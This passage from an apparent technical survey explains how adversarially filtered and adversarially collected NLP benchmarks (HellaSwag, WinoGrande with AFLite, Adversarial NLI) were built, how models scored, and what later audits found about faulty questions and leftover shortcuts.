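For the videos, making the questions answerable cost 29 points of difficulty.

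As with SWAG, selection partly explains how well people did. The team chose questions where workers agreed on the intended answer, and it disqualified workers who tended to prefer the generated endings.

### Results

People scored 95.6% on the finished test, and no model reached 50%. The human score comes from majority votes of five workers on 200 questions from each source, weighted by each source's share of the test set: 0.65 × 96.5 + 0.35 × 94.0 = 95.6. With 400 questions in total, the human score is accurate to about two points.

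| Model | Overall | Familiar categories | New categories | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 31.6% | 32.9% | 30.2% | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 33.3% | 34.2% | 32.3% | 36.6% | 31.5% |
| BERT-Base | 40.5% | 42.8% | 38.3% | 45.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT | 41.7% | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.8% | 40.5% |
| BERT-Large | 47.3% | 49.7% | 45.0% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| People | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

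HellaSwag's questions were also much harder for older models such as ESIM with ELMo, which had scored 59.2% on SWAG. BERT-Large scored highest of the models, even though it had been used to filter the questions. Its score was about 5 points lower on unfamiliar activities, which made no difference to people. BERT-Large trailed people by almost 50 points, so unfamiliarity explains only a small part of the gap.

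FastText did slightly better on HellaSwag than on SWAG, where its best score was 29.0%. SWAG's filter had included two models much like fastText. HellaSwag's filter used BERT, a much stronger model, but it did not remove simple word clues any more thoroughly than SWAG's filter had.

Some of BERT-Large's mistakes look like failures of common sense. In a question about knife sharpening, it chose with certainty the ending in which a man uses the knife to smooth the sharpening stone. Other mistakes suggest that it was matching vocabulary. One question draws on a WikiHow article about blaming technology for unfinished homework. The ending labeled correct is that most people, including the teacher, have had such problems. BERT gave this ending a probability of 29% and gave 62% to one about flying at high speed on a plane and needing a traffic report. The HellaSwag team thought BERT chose that ending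 because it mentions planes, traffic and a laptop.

### How much the difficulty depended on the filter

The team wanted to know how well models stronger than BERT-Large would do on HellaSwag. None was available, so it simulated the situation by weakening the filter. It rebuilt the WikiHow questions with each of five filters (SWAG's style models, an LSTM with ELMo, GPT, BERT-Base and BERT-Large) and tested BERT-Large on every version, without having people check the questions.

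When BERT-Base was the filter, BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters but otherwise works the same way, scored 63%. The team concluded that a stronger model would do better but that a wider gap between filter and model was "not enough to solve the task".

The same number can also be read less favorably, because it means that a threefold increase in model size closed roughly two fifths of the gap to people. BERT-Large scored about 41% on questions filtered by BERT-Large, while people scored 93.5%. The experiment also tested only a modest change, and only in size, since both versions of BERT learned from the same text. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but much more training, scored 85.2% in a *HellaSwag* leaderboard entry dated July 2019, two months after the dataset appeared.

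### Faults in the questions

People's high score shows that they can usually find the intended answer, but the questions may still be badly written or the distractors implausible. Later readers have complained about both problems.

Surge AI, a data-labeling company, had its workers examine 300 random validation questions, and they found faults in 107 (36%). A question counted as faulty if another option seemed at least as good as the gold answer, or if a reader could rule out a distractor without looking at the context. In one question, men are playing lacrosse in a large field. The gold answer has them "running side to side of the ield" [sic]. A distractor, in which they "are in a field running around playing lacrosse", is arguably better.

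Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, used language models to label the whole validation set. The first version of their paper relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 2026 revision on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions put to the two models were not identical, but three of the categories are close enough to compare:

| Fault | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
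| At least one nonsensical or implausible distractor | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| Language errors in at least one distractor | 39.4% | 68.6% |
| Another option as good as the gold answer | 21.1% | 8.0% |

Each question has three distractors, so if faults were spread independently, 85.1% of questions would have at least one implausible distractor if 47% of all distractors were implausible. Many questions may therefore still have one or two usable distractors.

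The models give similar estimates of how common implausible distractors are, but human annotators differ widely. Chizhov and colleagues had two people label 100 questions, and they gave the same answer on this point for only 40. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.24, meaning they agreed less often than expected by chance. The published agreement rates and F1 scores imply that one annotator found an incoherent distractor in about 90 questions and the other in about 30. Gemini matched the stricter annotator on 79 questions and the more lenient one on 47. The 85.1% is therefore a strict reader's estimate, and a lenient reader might put the figure closer to a third, near Surge AI's result.

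The estimate of language errors is more reliable. The annotators agreed with each other on 73 of the 100 questions, with an alpha of 0.48, and Gemini agreed with each of them about as often. The estimate that 8.0% of questions have several correct options is the least reliable of the three. When the annotators listed alternatives as good as the gold answer, their lists overlapped by only 7%, and Chizhov and colleagues left this category out of their later analysis because they considered it too subjective.

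The two annotators chose the same option as best 86% of the time. Gemini's answers matched one annotator's on 89% of the questions and the other's on 95%. In the first version of the paper, Claude accepted the gold answer for 96.3% of the questions, but its instructions included the intended answer, so this is weak evidence that the answer key is right.

The contexts also have language errors, which Claude found in 95.7% of those from ActivityNet and 12.9% of those from WikiHow. The ActivityNet contexts are captions written by people, and GPT wrote only the wrong endings, so Chizhov and colleagues were wrong to blame GPT for the errors in these contexts. Adversarial filtering does not change the contexts, so anyone who builds a benchmark from careless text has to correct it separately.

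Faults in a question can raise or lower a model's score, depending on which part of the question they affect. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, answered 62% of all questions correctly. It scored 64% on questions with an implausible distractor, which implies roughly 50% on questions without one. On the few questions where the answer marked correct was incoherent, it scored 38%. Choosing the ending in better English can therefore gain a model points on one question and lose them on another, and a single accuracy figure combines both effects.

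HellaSwag does even worse when judged by teachers' rules for writing exams. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to check 12 benchmarks against 19 such rules, for example that the question should be clear, the distractors plausible and the options grammatically consistent with the question. Every HellaSwag question broke at least two rules. But a check that every question fails can't help a benchmark builder find the bad ones, and some of the violations probably come from the format, since a HellaSwag item is an unfinished passage with no explicit question. GPT-5 agreed with human judgments about individual rules 81% of the time, compared with 74% for a program that never reports a violation.

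### Why the filtering favored absurd endings

Many of the odd distractors are a predictable result of the selection procedure. GPT's endings for a given context range from sensible to garbled. The filter removes those that BERT correctly classifies as machine-written, whatever their quality. Workers then remove those that seem reasonable. An ending is most likely to survive both stages if BERT misclassifies it as human-written and people find it clearly wrong.

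Some of these endings are wrong because of how the world works, such as one in which a driver stops at a red light for no more than two seconds. Others are bad text that BERT failed to recognize as bad. In a question about a bearded man who is about to shave, one distractor leads into "another man playing another person's flute", which a reader can reject without knowing that the man is about to shave.

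The HellaSwag team deliberately sought distractors that people would find ridiculous, but the procedure didn't distinguish between endings that are absurd in their context and endings that are absurd anywhere. This hardly affected the scores in 2019, because BERT missed both kinds. A later model with a better command of English can immediately reject the second kind, so its score rises even if it is no better at predicting what happens next.

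Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in six DeepMind models of different sizes trained on the same text. Without any training on HellaSwag, each model selected the ending to which it assigned the highest probability per word, first with the context and then without it.

| Parameters | Endings only | Context and endings | Difference |
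|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 25.8% | 28.0% | 2.2 |
| 117 million | 29.2% | 33.5% | 4.3 |
| 417 million | 35.6% | 44.1% | 8.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 43.2% | 56.7% | 13.5 |
| 7.1 billion | 50.4% | 69.5% | 19.1 |
| 280 billion | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 |

Given only the endings, the smallest model could barely tell the real one from the distractors, while the largest picked it more than half the time. The endings alone accounted for almost 60% of the largest model's advantage over guessing. The last column, the difference between the scores with and without the context, grows at every step, so the larger models also made better use of the context. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend judging models by this difference instead of the full score.

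Larger models don't gain this way on every test. On WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two options a pronoun refers to, accuracy without the context stayed between 48% and 53% at every model size.

Memorization is another possible explanation for high scores without the context. The correct WikiHow endings come from public web pages, so a model trained on web text may have read the original article. This is less likely for Hoffmann and colleagues' models, which were trained on a dataset whose makers had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the tests. *Artifacts or Abduction* describes a direct check on four other models. The researchers replaced all four options with copies of the correct answer and asked each model for the letter of the correct option. Only a model that had memorized the letter could do better than guessing, and none did meaningfully better. The check can't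 detect whether a model has read the WikiHow article without seeing the test question.

The same paper also showed models one ending at a time and asked whether it was correct. On HellaSwag, two of the four models, Mixtral and Phi-2, did better this way than when they saw all four endings together. They could often judge an ending without comparing it with the others, as one would expect if many distractors are faulty in themselves. But three of the four models did even better when they first guessed the missing context and then answered, so some of the success without the context may come from models reconstructing the situation.

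### How often the context changes the answer

Chizhov and colleagues removed the context and the activity label from every validation question and compared each model's choices before and after. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same. Replacing the context with "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text gave similar results. They concluded that the context doesn't decide the model's choice in about 68% of cases, and that HellaSwag therefore can't accurately measure commonsense reasoning.

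The 68% includes every question on which a model gave the same answer both times, whether right or wrong. On average, models repeated a right answer on about 45% of questions and a wrong one on about 23%, but these proportions vary greatly between models. In the table below, "probability" means that the model picked the most probable ending, and "chosen" means that it saw all four endings and named one.

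| Model and method | Score with context | Score without context | Unchanged, right | Unchanged, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, probability | 45% | 37% | 32% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, probability | 62% | 47% | 43% | 26% |
| OLMo 2 32B, probability | 87% | 65% | 64% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 32B, chosen | 86% | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, chosen | 92% | 70% | 67% | 3% |

For Pythia, the unchanged wrong answers outnumber the right ones. They are evidence that the model is weak, not that the questions are easy to answer without the context. Chizhov and colleagues use them to make a better argument. A model that had memorized the test would give right answers in both conditions, so the repeated wrong answers must have some other cause.

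Unchanged right answers don't show that a model ignored the context either. Suppose an ideal model scored 100% with the context and could guess 65% of the answers without it. Then 65% of its choices would stay the same. The share of unchanged answers therefore adds little to the score without context, which is the familiar partial-input result. Qwen's accuracy rose from 70% without the context to 92% with it, so most of its mistakes were corrected. The method also matters, since the two rows for OLMo differ by 15 points when the context is missing.

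Chizhov and colleagues also counted how many of their ten models could answer each question without the context:

| At least this many models | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 39% |
| 10 | 18% |

The 75% in the first row means very little, because ten programs guessing independently would produce at least one right answer for 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, of the questions. The actual figure is lower because the models tend to make the same choices.

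The last row is much stronger evidence. All ten models were right on 18% of questions, whereas ten independent guessers would all be right on about one in a million. The models aren't independent, and they might share an arbitrary preference, such as for long endings. But each question has three wrong endings, so an arbitrary preference would favor a wrong ending three times as often as the right one, and all ten models would be wrong on at least 54% of questions. They were all wrong on only 25%. So for close to a fifth of HellaSwag, the endings contain a real clue that even models with a billion parameters can use.

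Length is one such clue. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the correct answer was the longest option and 59% when a wrong answer was the longest. Longer texts tend to have a higher average probability per word because their later words can be predicted from more preceding text, so the scoring method itself may favor longer options.

Removing the context tests whether a model needs it. Another test is to reword the question and see whether a right answer reflects knowledge that the model can use elsewhere. GPT-4o, for example, has answered a commonsense question correctly and then failed on variants that required the same knowledge in a different form, such as reasoning in the opposite direction. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a correct choice among four endings is weak evidence that a model understands the situation in general.

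### Keeping only the best questions

In the first version of their paper, Chizhov and colleagues released GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag without the questions they considered faulty. They removed questions with language errors, a nonsensical context or gold answer, several correct options, options of very different lengths, or ethical problems. They also removed every question that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the context. This left 1,525 of the 10,042 validation questions.

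The larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and the smaller ones scored lower. Without the context, the smaller models scored below 25%. Chizhov and colleagues had chosen the questions partly because these same models failed on them, so this result doesn't prove that the clues are gone. A fair check would need models that took no part in the selection.

A score below chance can also be a sign that filtering created a new clue. One rule removed questions whose correct answer was noticeably longer than the other options, but no rule removed questions with a noticeably long distractor. So when one option in a remaining question is noticeably longer than the others, it is always wrong. Gururangan and colleagues had warned about this problem when they discussed deleting contradictions that contain "no".

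## AFLite and WinoGrande: deleting predictable items from a finished dataset

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", automates the kind of deletion that produced GoldenSwag. It works in rounds, rescoring the remaining questions in each one. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *WinoGrande* to build the commonsense test of the same name.

AFLite removes whole questions, whereas SWAG's filtering replaces wrong answers with new ones. AFLite can therefore work on a finished dataset in which people wrote all the options, which avoids mixing human and machine writing. However, removing questions shrinks the dataset. In WinoGrande, AFLite deleted about three quarters of the questions it was given.

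### Twin sentences

WinoGrande imitates the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose pronoun questions come in pairs called twins. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The pairing helps because a clue that doesn't depend on the changed word points to the same answer in both twins, so it is wrong for one of them, as *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains. For example, always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun gets exactly half of the questions right.

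Good twins are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the originals, managed about three pairs an hour. For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers 40 cents a pair. To stop workers from repeating themselves, the researchers gave each one a random WikiHow article and required both twins to include a word from it. The twins also had to share at least 70% of their words. WinoGrande puts a blank where the original challenge has a pronoun.

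Three other workers checked each question. It passed if most of them answered correctly, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words around the blank didn't give the answer away.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Workers write | 77,000 |
| Pass the check by other workers | 53,000 |
| Enter AFLite | 47,000 |
| Survive AFLite | 12,282 |

The questions left after filtering make up the whole validation set (1,267 questions) and test set (1,767), plus 9,248 training questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues also released about 31,700 deleted questions as extra training data, bringing the full training set to 40,938.

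### The algorithm

For WinoGrande, AFLite had six steps:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a small part of the data (6,000 questions, including 1,000 for validation), then discard that part.
2. Use this model to turn every other question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text. The embeddings never change after this.
3. Choose 10,000 questions at random, train a linear classifier to predict their answers from the embeddings, and have it predict the answers to all the other questions. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
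4. Score each question *e* by how often the classifiers that hadn't trained on it were right: score(*e*) = correct predictions of *e* / all predictions of *e*.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, leaving alone any that score below 0.75.
6. Repeat from step 3 until a round deletes fewer than 500 questions or no more than 10,000 remain.

A linear classifier only multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, so training one takes little compute. WinoGrande's filtering trained about 4,000 of these classifiers over more than 60 rounds. Retraining BERT in every round, as HellaSwag's filtering did, takes far more compute.

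The scores become less reliable as the dataset shrinks. In the first round, each question is left out of training often enough to receive about 50 predictions. By the last rounds, most of the remaining questions are in each training sample, so the average question receives only about 14.

### Five questions, two rounds

The questions below are shortened from examples in the WinoGrande paper, and the scores are invented. Ten classifiers each train on two questions and predict the other three. The threshold is 0.75, and each round can delete up to two questions.

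| Question | Answer | Right / predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monkey plays with the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds ___ exciting | balls | 6 / 6 | 1.00 |
| The same, with "dull" | blocks | 5 / 6 | 0.83 |
| William climbs easy walls and Jason hard ones because ___ is weak | William | 4 / 5 | 0.80 |
| Robert got up at 9 and Samuel at 6, so ___ had less time before school | Robert | 3 / 7 | 0.43 |
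| A bottle and a toy fell; the child was hungry, so the ___ stopped his crying | bottle | 2 / 6 | 0.33 |

Three questions reach the threshold, but this round deletes only the two about the monkey. The procedure then trains ten new classifiers, each on two of the remaining three questions. Suppose they answer William's question correctly 3 times out of 4, and the questions about Robert and the bottle 1 time out of 3 each. William's question scores exactly 0.75, so it is deleted too. Because this round deleted fewer than two questions, the procedure stops. If William's score had fallen to 0.50 after the monkey questions were deleted, his question would have stayed in the dataset.

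The real AFLite also removed the monkey and William questions and kept the other two. Sakaguchi and colleagues explain that the deleted questions share a pattern of positive and negative words. In the monkey question, the positive word "exciting" refers to the balls, which the monkey loves, and the negative word "dull" refers to the blocks, which he ignores. No single word reveals the answer, so a filter based on word counts would miss the pattern. But knowing that a monkey plays with things that excite him is also common sense, and AFLite can't distinguish that knowledge from a shortcut.

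### Results on WinoGrande

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the finished test and BERT 64.9%. Guessing scores 50%, and a majority vote of three workers scored 94.0%. When the models saw only the words around the blank, RoBERTa scored 50.0% and BERT 51.9%.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, confirmed that WinoGrande has few clues of this kind. They gave RoBERTa only the part of the sentence with the blank or pronoun, and it scored 53% on WinoGrande's validation questions but 65% on the original, expert-written challenge. They caution that WinoGrande's low score may partly reflect unnatural sentences, such as "I bought a steel property at the same time as my wooden property."

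AFLite also damaged the twin design, because it scores each question separately and can delete one twin while keeping the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the surviving questions are no longer in pairs. In the validation set, Elazar and colleagues found only 568 questions with a twin. RoBERTa got 71.5% of these right but 78.3% of the whole set, which implies about 84% on the questions without a twin. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the unpaired questions contain clues to the answer. Another possible reason is that the model trained on the missing twins, since the deleted questions became training data. RoBERTa got both twins right in 58% of the intact pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

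A footnote in the WinoGrande paper reports the most puzzling result. RoBERTa learned nothing useful from the training questions that had survived the filter:

| RoBERTa's training questions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full training set, including deleted questions (40,938) | 79.1% |
| Part of the full training set (10,234) | 74.7% |
| Only questions that survived AFLite (9,248) | about 50% |

The last two training sets are similar in size, so RoBERTa must have learned something from the deleted questions that helped on the surviving ones. Either it learned some real inference from them, or AFLite left some of their shortcuts in the test.

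### Filtering SNLI

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave AFLite a mathematical justification and tried it on existing datasets. They define the ideal result as the subset *S* of a dataset, with at least *n* items, for which *R* is lowest:

*R*(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σᵢ (expected accuracy on item *i* when it is left out of training)

|*S*| is the number of items in the subset, and the accuracy is that of simple classifiers using fixed embeddings. This mirrors SWAG's aim of a high loss on left-out examples, but AFLite pursues it by choosing which items to keep. Checking every possible subset is impractical, so it deletes the most predictable items a batch at a time.

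The first test of AFLite used artificial data with a planted clue. The points lay in two concentric rings, which a linear classifier can't separate, but 75% of the points also carried extra numbers that revealed which ring they were in. AFLite removed most of the clue's usefulness and kept the ring pattern. Where the rings were furthest apart, filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

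On SNLI, AFLite with RoBERTa embeddings reduced the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the validation pairs, and compared the filtered training set with a random sample of 92,000 training pairs.

| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | AFLite 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
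| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Random deletion lowered RoBERTa's score by only 4 points, so the smaller amount of training data doesn't explain the 30-point drop. But the model was both trained and tested on filtered pairs, so the drop combines the effects of filtering the training data and filtering the test. The WinoGrande footnote suggests that training only on filtered items can make a model much worse. Training on all of SNLI and testing on the filtered pairs would show how much harder the test had become.

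RoBERTa's accuracy also fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

### Accuracy on other tests

If AFLite removes shortcuts, a model trained on the filtered data should do better on tests where those shortcuts fail. Le Bras and colleagues tested this with a milder version of the filter that kept 182,000 SNLI pairs. They trained RoBERTa five times on each dataset and averaged the results. The HANS scores below are for non-entailments, which the word-overlap rules misclassify.

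| Test | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| NLI Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests, meaning | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests, typos | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The filtered data clearly helped on HANS, even compared with three times as much unfiltered data, although the constituent score varied a lot between runs. The pairs that AFLite removed had more word overlap than those it kept, so one would expect the largest gain on HANS. On the other tests, the filtered and full datasets gave scores within 3 points of each other, and the random sample did best on world knowledge.

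Le Bras and colleagues also took models trained on SNLI and trained them further on Adversarial NLI's three training sets. The model first trained on the filtered SNLI data scored 65.1% on the first round, compared with 58.5% for the one first trained on all of SNLI, but it led by only 0.8 and 2.7 points on the other two rounds.

These results support using AFLite to choose training data that discourages reliance on word overlap. They give weaker support for using the stricter 92,000-pair version as a benchmark, because the models in these experiments trained on the milder version.

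### The 2018 objections

Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deleting easy items can create new clues and remove real inferences. AFLite repeats its filtering to catch new clues, because a clue that appears after one deletion can raise an item's score in the next round. Le Bras and colleagues tested the value of repetition by filtering SNLI in a single round with a single model, down to the same size as the full procedure left it. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the result, almost 10 points more than after the full procedure.

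The later rounds therefore found many more predictable items, but they can catch a new clue only if a linear classifier can detect it in embeddings computed at the start. They also upset SNLI's balance of labels. Le Bras and colleagues note that the filtered version has many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so a model can now gain by favoring "neutral". Some or all of the 48.5% hypothesis-only score's advantage over 33% could come from this imbalance, which makes the score hard to interpret without the new majority-class baseline.

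Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may also remove items that are simply easy. In one deleted pair, the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." They suggest that future methods should also consider human accuracy before and after filtering.

On SNLI, the human error rate nearly doubled after filtering, from 11.9% to 22.2%. Some of the remaining pairs are subtler, but others probably have wrong labels. AFLite keeps a mislabeled item if the classifiers predict the sensible label, because the mismatch gives the item a low score. One remaining pair, which the paper presents as more challenging, has the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". It is labeled neutral, but many readers would call it an entailment.

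### Audits of WinoGrande

Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and another creator of the original challenge, wrote that WinoGrande's questions "are often flawed". In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, one of two audits from 2025, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues translated the test portion by hand and found that 89 of its 1,767 questions (5%) were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Four open models averaged 56.5% on these questions in English, close to guessing, and 81.3% on most of the others. After the translators corrected the faulty questions, the models scored about as well on them in Estonian as on the rest.

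A 5% fault rate matters more as scores rise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7% on the English test, which means about 94 mistakes, and faulty questions could account for a large share of them. Ojastu and colleagues examined only questions that AFLite had kept. A similar audit of the deleted questions would be needed to tell whether the filter raised the share of faulty ones.

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, found 82 faulty questions among the 1,267 in the validation portion (6.5%), including some with grammatical errors and some that a model could answer by word association. They reworded the others to put the blank at the end. All ten models in their main comparison scored lower on the reworded questions, with Llama 2 70B falling from 78% to 70%. Memorization probably doesn't explain the drop, because Pythia 12B fell from 63% to 52% although its training data contained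 none of the validation questions.

Gevers and colleagues suggest that AFLite may no longer be effective against large language models. Their experiment can't establish this, because they changed how they scored the answers when they reworded the questions. On the original questions, they compared the probability of the words after the blank, which are the same for both options. On the reworded questions, they compared the probability of the options themselves, so a model may favor the shorter or more common word. They acknowledge that the new scoring method could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

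## Adversarial NLI: paying people to write examples that a model gets wrong

Whereas AFLite can only keep or delete existing examples, adversarial data collection has people write new ones to fool a particular model, called the target model. *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) collected its examples this way in three rounds, with a stronger target model each time.

### Earlier contests between writers and models

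*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest called Build It Break It, The Language Edition. "Builder" teams supplied programs that judged whether a sentence from a movie review was positive or negative. "Breaker" teams made small changes to sentences to expose the programs' weaknesses. For example, a breaker could change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" in the hope that a program would treat "mad" as negative. The original and changed sentences formed a pair, which broke a program if the program got only one of them right. Each of the six programs broke on 24 to 29% of the pairs.

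The breakers saw the programs' answers only on some practice sentences, so they couldn't test ideas on the programs as they wrote. The organizers later found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check them in future contests.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but that a BERT classifier marked as safe. Workers got immediate feedback and could earn up to five points, with two tries for each point. After every round of 1,000 messages, the team retrained the classifier, and workers in the next round had to fool both the new version and the original. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

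The writers adapted to the classifier by avoiding profanity. None of a sample of 100 messages from the first round contained any, compared with 13% of messages that other workers had written without a model. When the task changed from writing single messages to replying in a conversation, the average score rose again to 2.89. The classifier had become harder to fool with single messages, but much of that improvement didn't carry over to replies. For example, one worker answered somebody who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is offensive only as a reply.

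*CODAH*, a commonsense test in SWAG's format, came from a similar contest. Most of its writers were computer science students, who earned extra credit when a question fooled a BERT model trained on SWAG. They earned the same credit again if it also fooled a model that had been trained on other submissions as well, which discouraged students from all using the same trick. In one question, a woman is walking two dogs and carrying a cat to her car. The right answer is that she "puts all three animals in the back seat before driving off", and the wrong answers give other numbers of animals.

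Four researchers read all 4,149 submissions and removed about a third of them for faults such as wrong answers, several sensible answers or bad spelling. People got 95.3% of the remaining questions right. BERT scored 67.5% on complete questions and 52.2% when it saw only the answer options, so it could get almost two thirds of its advantage over random guessing without seeing the question. Some distractors were impossible in any context, such as a man phoning his mother to tell her he doesn't have his phone.

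### One round, step by step

ANLI combined live feedback, retraining and checks by other people. A round had six steps:

1. A worker, the writer, receives a short passage as the premise and a target label: entailment, neutral or contradiction.
2. The writer composes a hypothesis that should have that label.
3. The target model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
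4. If the model chooses the target label, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. If it chooses another label, the writer explains why the model was probably wrong.
5. Two other workers, the verifiers, check each pair that fooled the model. If they disagree, a third verifier breaks the tie.
6. The team divides the examples into training, development and test sets, trains a stronger model on the new and old data, and starts the next round.

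The instructions described the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither, to make the task easier to understand. Pay increased as the rounds became harder, and writers received a bonus for each model error that the verifiers confirmed.

One example from the second round went through every step. The passage defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which work at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." RoBERTa labeled this an entailment. The writer explained that melee weapons are good for fighting hand to hand "but NOT ranged". One verifier chose contradiction and another chose neutral, perhaps because the definition doesn't rule out throwing an axe. A third chose contradiction, so the pair kept its label and went into the development set.

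What happened to an example depended on the model's answer and the verifiers' votes:

| Outcome | Where the example went |
|---|---|
| The model chose the target label | training set, without any check |
| The model was wrong and verifiers confirmed the writer's label | training, development or test set |
| Verifiers agreed on a different label from the writer's | training set |
| Verifiers reached no agreement | discarded |

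The target models predicted the intended label for more than 80% of the hypotheses. ANLI's training set therefore consists mostly of failed attempts to fool a model, whose labels nobody checked. The development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors.

### The three rounds

The target model in the first round was BERT-Large. In the other two rounds it was a group of RoBERTa models trained from different random starting points. The system picked one at random for each turn so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. In the second round, the team added FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to the training data.

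| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large group | RoBERTa-Large group |
| Its NLI training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | the same, FEVER and round 1 | the same and round 2 |
| Source of the passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and five other types |
| Number of passages | 2,100 | 2,700 | 6,000 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,360 | 100,459 |
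| Development / test examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Tries allowed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Average tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |
| Apparent model error rate | 29.45% | 16.52% | 17.44% |
| Confirmed model error rate | 18.18% | 8.04% | 8.59% |

The third round added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, WikiHow instructions, and passages from an older entailment dataset. (The paper's table of statistics gives totals of 2,200 development and 2,200 test examples, but the rounds add up to 3,200 of each.)

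*Adversarial NLI* cites the growing number of tries and amount of time writers needed as evidence that the rounds became harder. The number of tries is weak evidence, because the limit doubled after the first round. The confirmed error rate is a better measure. It more than halved between the first two rounds, then rose slightly in the third, when the passages also changed. On the third round's Wikipedia passages alone, it was 6.92%, only about a point lower than in the second round. Most of the measured progress therefore came between the first and second rounds, when the team both replaced BERT with RoBERTa and added training data.

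### Why other people have to check the examples

When a model disagrees with a writer, either of them may be wrong. The share of apparent errors that the verifiers didn't confirm follows from the two error rates:

unconfirmed share = 1 − (confirmed error rate / apparent error rate)

This share is 38% in the first round (1 − 18.18/29.45) and 51% in both the second and third. Without verification, people would not have supported the writer's label on about half of the test items in those two later rounds.

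The unconfirmed share grew because the models improved while the writers' reliability changed little. Unconfirmed errors made up 11.3% of all submitted hypotheses in the first round, 8.5% in the second and 8.9% in the third, while confirmed errors fell from 18.2% to about 8%. Verification becomes more important as the target model improves. If a later model made confirmed errors on only 2% of hypotheses and unconfirmed errors stayed at 8.5%, 81% of its apparent errors would be unconfirmed.

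Mislabeled examples add a little random noise to an ordinary dataset, but adversarial collection concentrates them, because a good model will disagree with most wrong labels. Collecting examples this way also gives writers an incentive to submit vague or misleading hypotheses, which ANLI tried to counter by paying the bonus only after verification.

Some unconfirmed items were probably valid inferences that the verifiers misunderstood. A test built with this check can't contain many items that most crowd workers get wrong, even when an expert could defend the answer.

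Agreement among the writers and first two verifiers was about as high on ANLI's test items as on SNLI. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.67 and 0.74, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. The comparison favors ANLI because the team had already excluded the pairs on which people couldn't agree. The paper doesn't report a human score from people who hadn't helped choose the items.

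### Test scores

The following scores are from the original paper. XLNet is another large language model from 2019, which the team tested but never used as a target. "Reserved annotators" are people whose examples appear only in the test set.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds | Reserved annotators |
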